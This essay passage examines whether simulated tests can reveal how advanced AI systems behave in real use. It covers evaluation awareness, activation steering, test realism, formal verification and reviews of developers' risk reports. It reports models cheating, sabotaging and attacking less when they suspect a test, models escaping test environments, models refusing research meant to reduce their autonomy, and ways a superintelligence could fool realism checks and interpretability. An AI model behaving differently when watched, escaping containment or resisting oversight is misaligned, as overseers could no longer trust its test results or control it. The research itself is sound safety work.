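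The type of task, rather than suspicion, might explain why models were safer in episodes where they suspected a test. Where visible reasoning was available, models suspected a test in 19% of the episodes that required a single answer and in only 6% of those that required step-by-step control. Single-answer episodes were also unsafe less often, at 21% compared with 43%. Episodes with suspicion could therefore be safer on average even if suspicion had no effect. Alt does not think that awareness systematically influenced the outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek decided that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was supposed to pour the chemicals, and did so.

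An experiment can keep the task the same and change only what the system believes about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning in which the model recognised that it was being evaluated. This is much better evidence that awareness affects behaviour. The researchers also found that training models not to scheme made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent benefit of the training may have come from that awareness.

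A simpler experiment is to tell the system that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, having done it in a couple of days. The line may also have done more than reveal a test, because it hints that the testers are looking for good behaviour. Still, a developer who had tested only the version with the extra line would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without it by a factor of about five.

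### Making tests more realistic

None of this matters if a system cannot distinguish a test from real use. Cannell hoped to prevent agents from making that distinction by raising them without any knowledge of computers, but the makers of language models have to make the tests convincing. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

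Two methods aim to make a simulated test look more like real use. In the first, a simulating model drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the model under test criticises each version, the simulator revises each one twice, and the copy picks the result that looks most like real use. In the second, the researchers run the model under test inside the same software that real coding agents use, so that its instructions and tools look realistic.

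To measure realism, a copy of the tested model was shown one simulated and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A perfect simulation would be chosen half the time. Repeated criticism raised the rate at which simulations were chosen from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Using real coding software raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone, though a model looking for differences could still easily recognise the tests.

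Ahlqvist and colleagues note that a model may not be checking whether it is being tested. They treat unprompted mentions of a test as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to identify a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

More realistic tests also produced different results. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatant requests for harm but complied with harmful requests that were part of routine work, so the cruder tests had made it look safer than it was. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests. Much of its earlier misconduct consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took only in contrived situations.

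The method relies on the tested model to identify what looks fake. That seems reasonable for present models, but a hostile superintelligence would have a strong reason to point out minor flaws and hide the one it planned to use to recognize tests. Its copies would presumably do the same. The keepers would then find that their tests were judged more realistic than real interactions in half of the comparisons, and would wrongly conclude that the system could not tell the two apart.

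If the keepers do manage to stage 19 perfect simulations for every real case, a different danger arises. A system in the real case would be right, on the evidence it has, to be 95% sure that the people around it are simulated. The hostile agent behaves, as the keepers wanted, but the considerate agent attacks a real person, thinking the person is probably simulated. Measures that restrain a system with bad aims can therefore make a well-meaning but careless one more dangerous.

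One option is to train systems so that their beliefs about being tested don't affect their behaviour. As cheema notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and to behave "as if the consequences may be real". A system that always did this would be safe to test even if it recognised every test. But the keepers would need to confirm that the training had worked, and a system that had only learned to look consistent in tests would pass the obvious tests.

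### Finding out what the system believed

People can run all these tests without understanding the system, but they need some understanding to interpret the results. To infer that good behaviour will continue once the system is deployed, they have to know whether it thought it was being tested, and whether it would have acted differently if it hadn't thought so. Both are facts about its inner workings that a record of its actions is not enough to establish.

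Asking a system whether it believes its surroundings are real is unreliable, since Mythos 5 said that an attack would hurt a real person and attacked anyway. The system may not have one consistent belief about this. In the 100 exercises, models often stated in one part of a run that an internet service was real and in another that it was simulated. Mythos 5 once concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, because it judged the site's security certificate to be genuine, but another model had made up the certificate. Elsewhere, Mythos 5 decided that the whole site, including the certificate, was fabricated.

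Behavioural experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge without anyone looking inside the system. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the facts in a summary and found that Mythos 5's attacks hardly depended on them. The single added line showed that Fable 5.2's cheating did depend on what it was told. But these experiments work only if the system believes the altered information. A superintelligence that recognised the alteration as part of a test could give whatever response would make it look safe, and its keepers would then have to find out what it really believed about the situation by some means it could not anticipate or control.

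## What kind of understanding would make simulated tests trustworthy

Keepers who cannot rely on what a system does or says in a test might learn more from interpretability research, which examines an AI system's internal workings to explain what it computes. Yampolskiy may be right that people could never fully understand a mind much larger than their own, but the keepers only need to understand what determines whether the system will behave in real use as it did in the test.

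### What each kind of knowledge adds to a test

The imaginary chess engine that plays to lose once the prize exceeds a million dollars shows how useful different kinds of knowledge are. An owner who knows only how to run the engine can stage thousands of games but has no reason to vary the prize, so the engine will have an excellent record.

If the owner also knows the engine's goals, including the exception for large prizes, the owner knows which game to stage. Testers of a superintelligence likewise need to know its goals so they can think of the opportunity that would tempt it. A rough idea of the goal is not enough, because "it wants to win" fits nearly every game the engine has played but gives the wrong forecast when the prize is two million dollars.

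Testers can learn something about a model's goals from its behaviour alone. When Souly and colleagues had models do research in a simulated AI company, they varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether a user was present. Two of the four models often refused to help, and the purpose of the research mattered most. They objected, for example, to research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. An automated grader also flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues warn that they might still have missed a model that would sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught.

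Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour would help with such hidden conditions. If the owner of the chess engine finds the line of code that compares the prize with a million, they can change the number to ten and watch the engine throw a game for twenty dollars. Reading the rest of the code would show whether anything else, such as the opponent's name, also makes the engine throw games.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog raises this issue for language models. When a model goes along with a harmful request in a simulation, the researchers want to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and carried on. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that misses the harm will probably do better as it gets smarter, while one that recognises the harm and carries on may just get better at causing it.

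The owner could also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A proof that the engine always plays the move it rates best when the prize is a million or less would cover more games than anyone could play. But a proof that the engine always makes legal moves would be just as rigorous, and it would hold even in the games the engine loses on purpose. The owner needs to know something about the engine's goals or mechanism to choose a property worth proving.

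### Finding and changing a model's belief that it is being tested

A large neural network has no line of code that checks for a test, so researchers look for something equivalent in its activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as the model reads a text. One common method has four steps:

1. Write many pairs of texts that are alike except that one presents the situation as a test and the other as real use.
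2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that separates "test" from "real use".
4. Run a safety test twice, once normally and once while shifting the activations away from "test", and compare the model's behaviour.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for the test texts and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number is related to testing. If a new scenario produces (2.8, 5), the researchers can set the first number to 1 and leave the second alone, since it may represent something else the model needs, such as what the user asked for. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and the difference usually involves many of them.

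If a model misbehaves in 1% of normal runs and 6% of runs with the shift, its belief that it was being tested was probably suppressing the misbehavior, and the 1% was a poor forecast. If the figure stays at 1%, either the belief made no difference or the shift failed to remove it. Asking the model whether it is in a test can help distinguish these two cases. The researchers should also try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

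In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues tried the method on a model whose hidden habit they knew. They had trained it to add type hints (notes saying what kind of data a piece of code handles) when it thought someone was evaluating it, and to add fewer in ordinary work. Shifting the activations made the model write code as it would in ordinary work, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned always meant a test. The researchers had computed the direction of the shift from the original model, before it acquired the habit. This is encouraging because people testing a system with a hidden habit would not have examples of the habit to work from. But type hints are harmless, and the model had no reason to hide its habit.

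Anthropic used a related method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's system card (2025) reports that it mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. The model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended at least partly on recognising them.

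Anthropic has since made interpretability part of its argument that its models are safe. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios with interpretability. Another Anthropic risk report still described the company's interpretability work as exploratory and listed it alongside simpler evidence, such as the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

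The direction may represent more than the researchers intended. Tests often contain suspicious details, so it might partly represent "something here is wrong", which also makes a model careful in real use. Removing the direction could make the model reckless, and the researchers would then overestimate how often it misbehaves after release.

The direction might also combine the belief that someone is judging the model's conduct with the belief that the people it deals with are simulated. A hostile system could attack once it no longer believed it was being judged, while a considerate one could refrain from attacking if it came to think the people were real. To separate the two beliefs, researchers would need some pairs of texts that differ only in whether the model is being judged and others that differ only in whether the people are real.

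If researchers could reliably suppress a model's belief that it is being tested, they might settle the disagreement that XenoSpectrum reported between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute over why newer Claude models attack outsiders less often. If the models still left outsiders alone without that belief, better training would be the likelier explanation.

Inspecting a superintelligence's activations has an advantage over questioning it, because a system probably has less control over its activations than over its words. But researchers can only look for ideas they can illustrate with examples. A superintelligence might represent its situation in terms people don't have, or keep several representations of it, so that removing the one researchers found would leave the others. It might also work out how the method operates and learn to influence the result. A successful experiment on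 Sonnet 4.5 therefore doesn't show that the method would work on a superintelligence.

### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues would build the understanding in from the start instead of looking for it in a finished network. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose which programs to write, as the Cambridge researchers also pointed out. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a small set of models and operations that provably have a desirable property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody has to check each one.

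This method can show that a network halts. An addition or a multiplication always finishes, so a layer made from a fixed number of them also finishes, and so does a network with a fixed number of layers. The method can also guarantee some facts about outputs. Suppose a network scores how likely a picture is to show a cat, and the score should lie between 0 and 1. If the final operation maps every number into that range, the score will stay within it whatever the rest of the network does.

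Melo and colleagues want the whole system to halt, including any agent that calls a model in a loop. The system must reach one of a limited number of final states and be unable to leave it. They suggest having few enough final states for human specialists to examine each one, perhaps about 32 (2⁵).

A counter can enforce the limit, but Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective that penalises it for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. The counter seems much safer, because a penalty works only if the system pursues the objective its designers gave it. Whether a trained system does so is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

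Guaranteeing that a system halts means a computer could in principle decide whether it is aligned, but it does not make the system aligned. An agent limited to a million steps can do harm on the tenth. The program HaltHarm hurts people as soon as its first line finishes, so guaranteeing that the first line halts would guarantee harm. Current language models already finish their computation for every token, which shows that halting alone provides little safety.

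The more important properties may not hold when engineers combine the parts. A program that reads confidential files is harmless if it cannot send anything, and a program that sends messages is harmless if it has no secrets to send, but a system made from both can leak the files. Somebody has to find a property that rules out serious harm and still holds when the parts are combined, and nobody has found one for the arithmetic operations that make up a neural network.

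Melo and colleagues also describe a way around a guarantee about a system's outputs. A user could translate a forbidden request into a form the system accepts, have the system answer it, and translate the answer back. A program that checked each output would approve them all, but the user would still get what the program was supposed to prevent.

Systems built like this may also be too limited to be worth building. Thirty-two final states could easily be enough for a lift controller, but it is hard to see how they could be enough for a research assistant if its final state includes the report it has written. Melo and colleagues accept that replacing rejected outputs with a harmless default can make a system less accurate, and that a strict time limit reduces what it can do. They leave applying their approach to language models for later work. The approach shows that some AI systems can be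 understood in advance, but it doesn't yet apply to the kind that people worry about.

### Modelling the world instead of the system

In Melo and colleagues' design, the judge needs to know what would happen if people acted on an output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses this need with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

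Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam that overflows when the water is 10 metres deep. According to the world model, tomorrow's depth is today's depth plus the inflow minus the release, and the inflow is never more than 3 metres. The specification requires the depth to stay below 10 metres. The water is now 8 metres deep, and the system proposes releasing 2 metres. Tomorrow's depth will be at most 8 + 3 − 2 = 9 metres, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a release of 1 metre, because the water could then reach 10 metres.

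The verification doesn't depend on why the system chose 2 metres, so it would work the same way for a hostile superintelligence as for a simple formula. The proof also covers every inflow up to 3 metres, while a simulated test shows what happens with the inflow the testers chose.

But suppose a storm brings 5 metres of water. The depth reaches 11 metres and the dam overflows, although the proof contained no mistake. Or suppose the released water floods a village downstream, which the specification didn't mention. To avoid these failures, the keepers have to understand rivers, storms and villages. Step 5 of the argument from comprehension is that the designers of a superintelligence don't understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues could accept that and reply that people need to understand the world around the system instead.

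This exchange works well when people understand the surroundings much better than they understand the system. It works less well for a system that negotiates with people or designs drugs, because the world model would have to include human minds or bodies. The system's intelligence also matters more than the dam example suggests. If an error in the world model affects one plan in a million, a system that picks plans without regard to the error will rarely run into it, but a hostile system that knows about the error can propose exactly that plan, and its keepers might never notice what the model left out.

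ARIA, a British government research agency, began funding work on this programme in 2024. By late 2026 AI systems had made proofs much less work to write, which helps with the verifier. World models are harder to build. Engineers can write down precisely how a computer chip should behave because other engineers designed it, but nobody has a comparable description of an economy.

### Proofs about the container

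Some impressive recent proofs cover the kind of ordinary software that a test environment might be built from. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

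The project started from fuzz tests, in which programmers feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 places where such tests enter the libraries that the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

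A proof can cover them by finding a fact that stays true at every step. Suppose a program copies a message into a space that holds 100 characters, using a counter to track how many it has copied. The counter starts at 0, and the program copies another character and adds 1 only if the counter is below 100. So whatever the message says, the counter never passes 100 and the program never writes outside the space. The busy beaver researchers used a similar idea when they looked for a set of configurations that a machine could never leave.

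Anthropic says that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases had to fix a bug before it could prove anything. Undetected bugs can let a model escape containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Memory errors are a common source of such flaws, and a container made from verified software would have fewer of them.

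The guarantees have limits, as EconoTimes notes. They apply only to the specified entry points and to a mathematical model of a computer that has a RISC-V chip and runs Linux. They don't cover faults in a real chip or larger inputs. Proofs about libraries also don't cover how people connect them. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models reached the real internet because of a misconfiguration. Proving every library in that environment free of crashes would not have closed the connection.

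Such proofs also wouldn't reveal anything about an AI system's aims. The software that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds the model's stored numbers. Somebody could prove that this software never crashes and never writes outside its own memory. That proof would still hold if the stored numbers were replaced with an equal quantity of different ones, so it would apply equally to a kind system and a murderous one. To prove that a system is kind, people would need a mathematical definition of kindness and a proof about the stored numbers themselves.

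A verified container would still be useful, because the keepers could run riskier tests in it. They would also have to consider harm through the channels they allow. The police in Philadelphia, for example, received a false tip through a web form that worked as its programmers intended.

### Learning from weaker systems first

Chalmers and Cannell both wanted people to study weaker AI systems before stronger ones, and the case for this is strong. If a test of a weak system misleads researchers, they can discover the mistake, survive it and correct the test, as OpenAI did after its failed forecast of calculator hacking. They can also practise interpretability on systems that are unlikely to defeat it.

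Developers already rely on experience with earlier models when they argue that a new one is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's strongest models at the time, partly because its earlier models, trained in similar ways, had not shown any. This inference depends on the report's claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If the earlier models could have hidden their misconduct, the lack of observed misalignment is much weaker evidence that the new ones are safe.

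Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes. Either would weaken the inference from old models to new ones. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

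In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

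Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the company's check. The review is also critical enough that it is hard to read as a favour to Anthropic.

METR's judgement is reasonable for the models it covers, but it rests mainly on their inability to carry out a catastrophic plan, which makes them fairly safe even if nobody understands their aims. That reason cannot apply to a superintelligence, which is by definition extremely capable, so the people overseeing it would have to rely on the kinds of evidence that METR found inadequate.

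METR had used similar reasoning a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. The review relied partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR also drew some confidence from several weeks of public use without a major incident.

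Evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a system, and it can also be incomplete. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August. It happened in a cybersecurity test, so it doesn't contradict METR's observation about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for about seven months, even at a company that keeps the transcripts.

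An argument from limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it nearly doubled between July 15, the date Anthropic's report covers, and October 20, when METR published its review. Over a year it would grow about tenfold. The paper also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the keepers may not notice when the argument stops working.

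A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), gives an example of such a delay. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models doing AI research had been low in July. However, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for this risk and that Anthropic had missed it.

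Extrapolating a system's aims is harder than extrapolating its abilities, because there may be no trend to follow. In Bostrom's example, a system that wants to make its sponsor happy does good work until it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Ten generations of weaker systems could have the same goal and never show the problem, so someone extrapolating from their records would expect the eleventh to behave well too.

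Simulated tests might be more trustworthy if researchers knew the mechanism behind a system's behavior. If they found that a weak system's goal was to produce signs of happiness, and that nothing in it represented the sponsor's wishes, they could predict trouble before any system was able to cause it. They could then look for the same mechanism in the next, stronger system. If that system worked differently inside, the old explanation would no longer apply, but the researchers would at least have a specific reason to stop relying on the record of past tests.

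This science is at an early stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems might try to take control away from people. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it instead of trusting the investigators' conclusions.

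Such investigators could publish forecasts based on a model's internal workings. They could predict how the model will behave in a situation it has never encountered, register the prediction as Williams and colleagues did, and then run the test. A series of successful predictions across models that differ greatly in ability would be better evidence of understanding than a clean record. But a superintelligence would still be more capable than the strongest system tested, and the keepers would have to judge whether their explanations applied to it.
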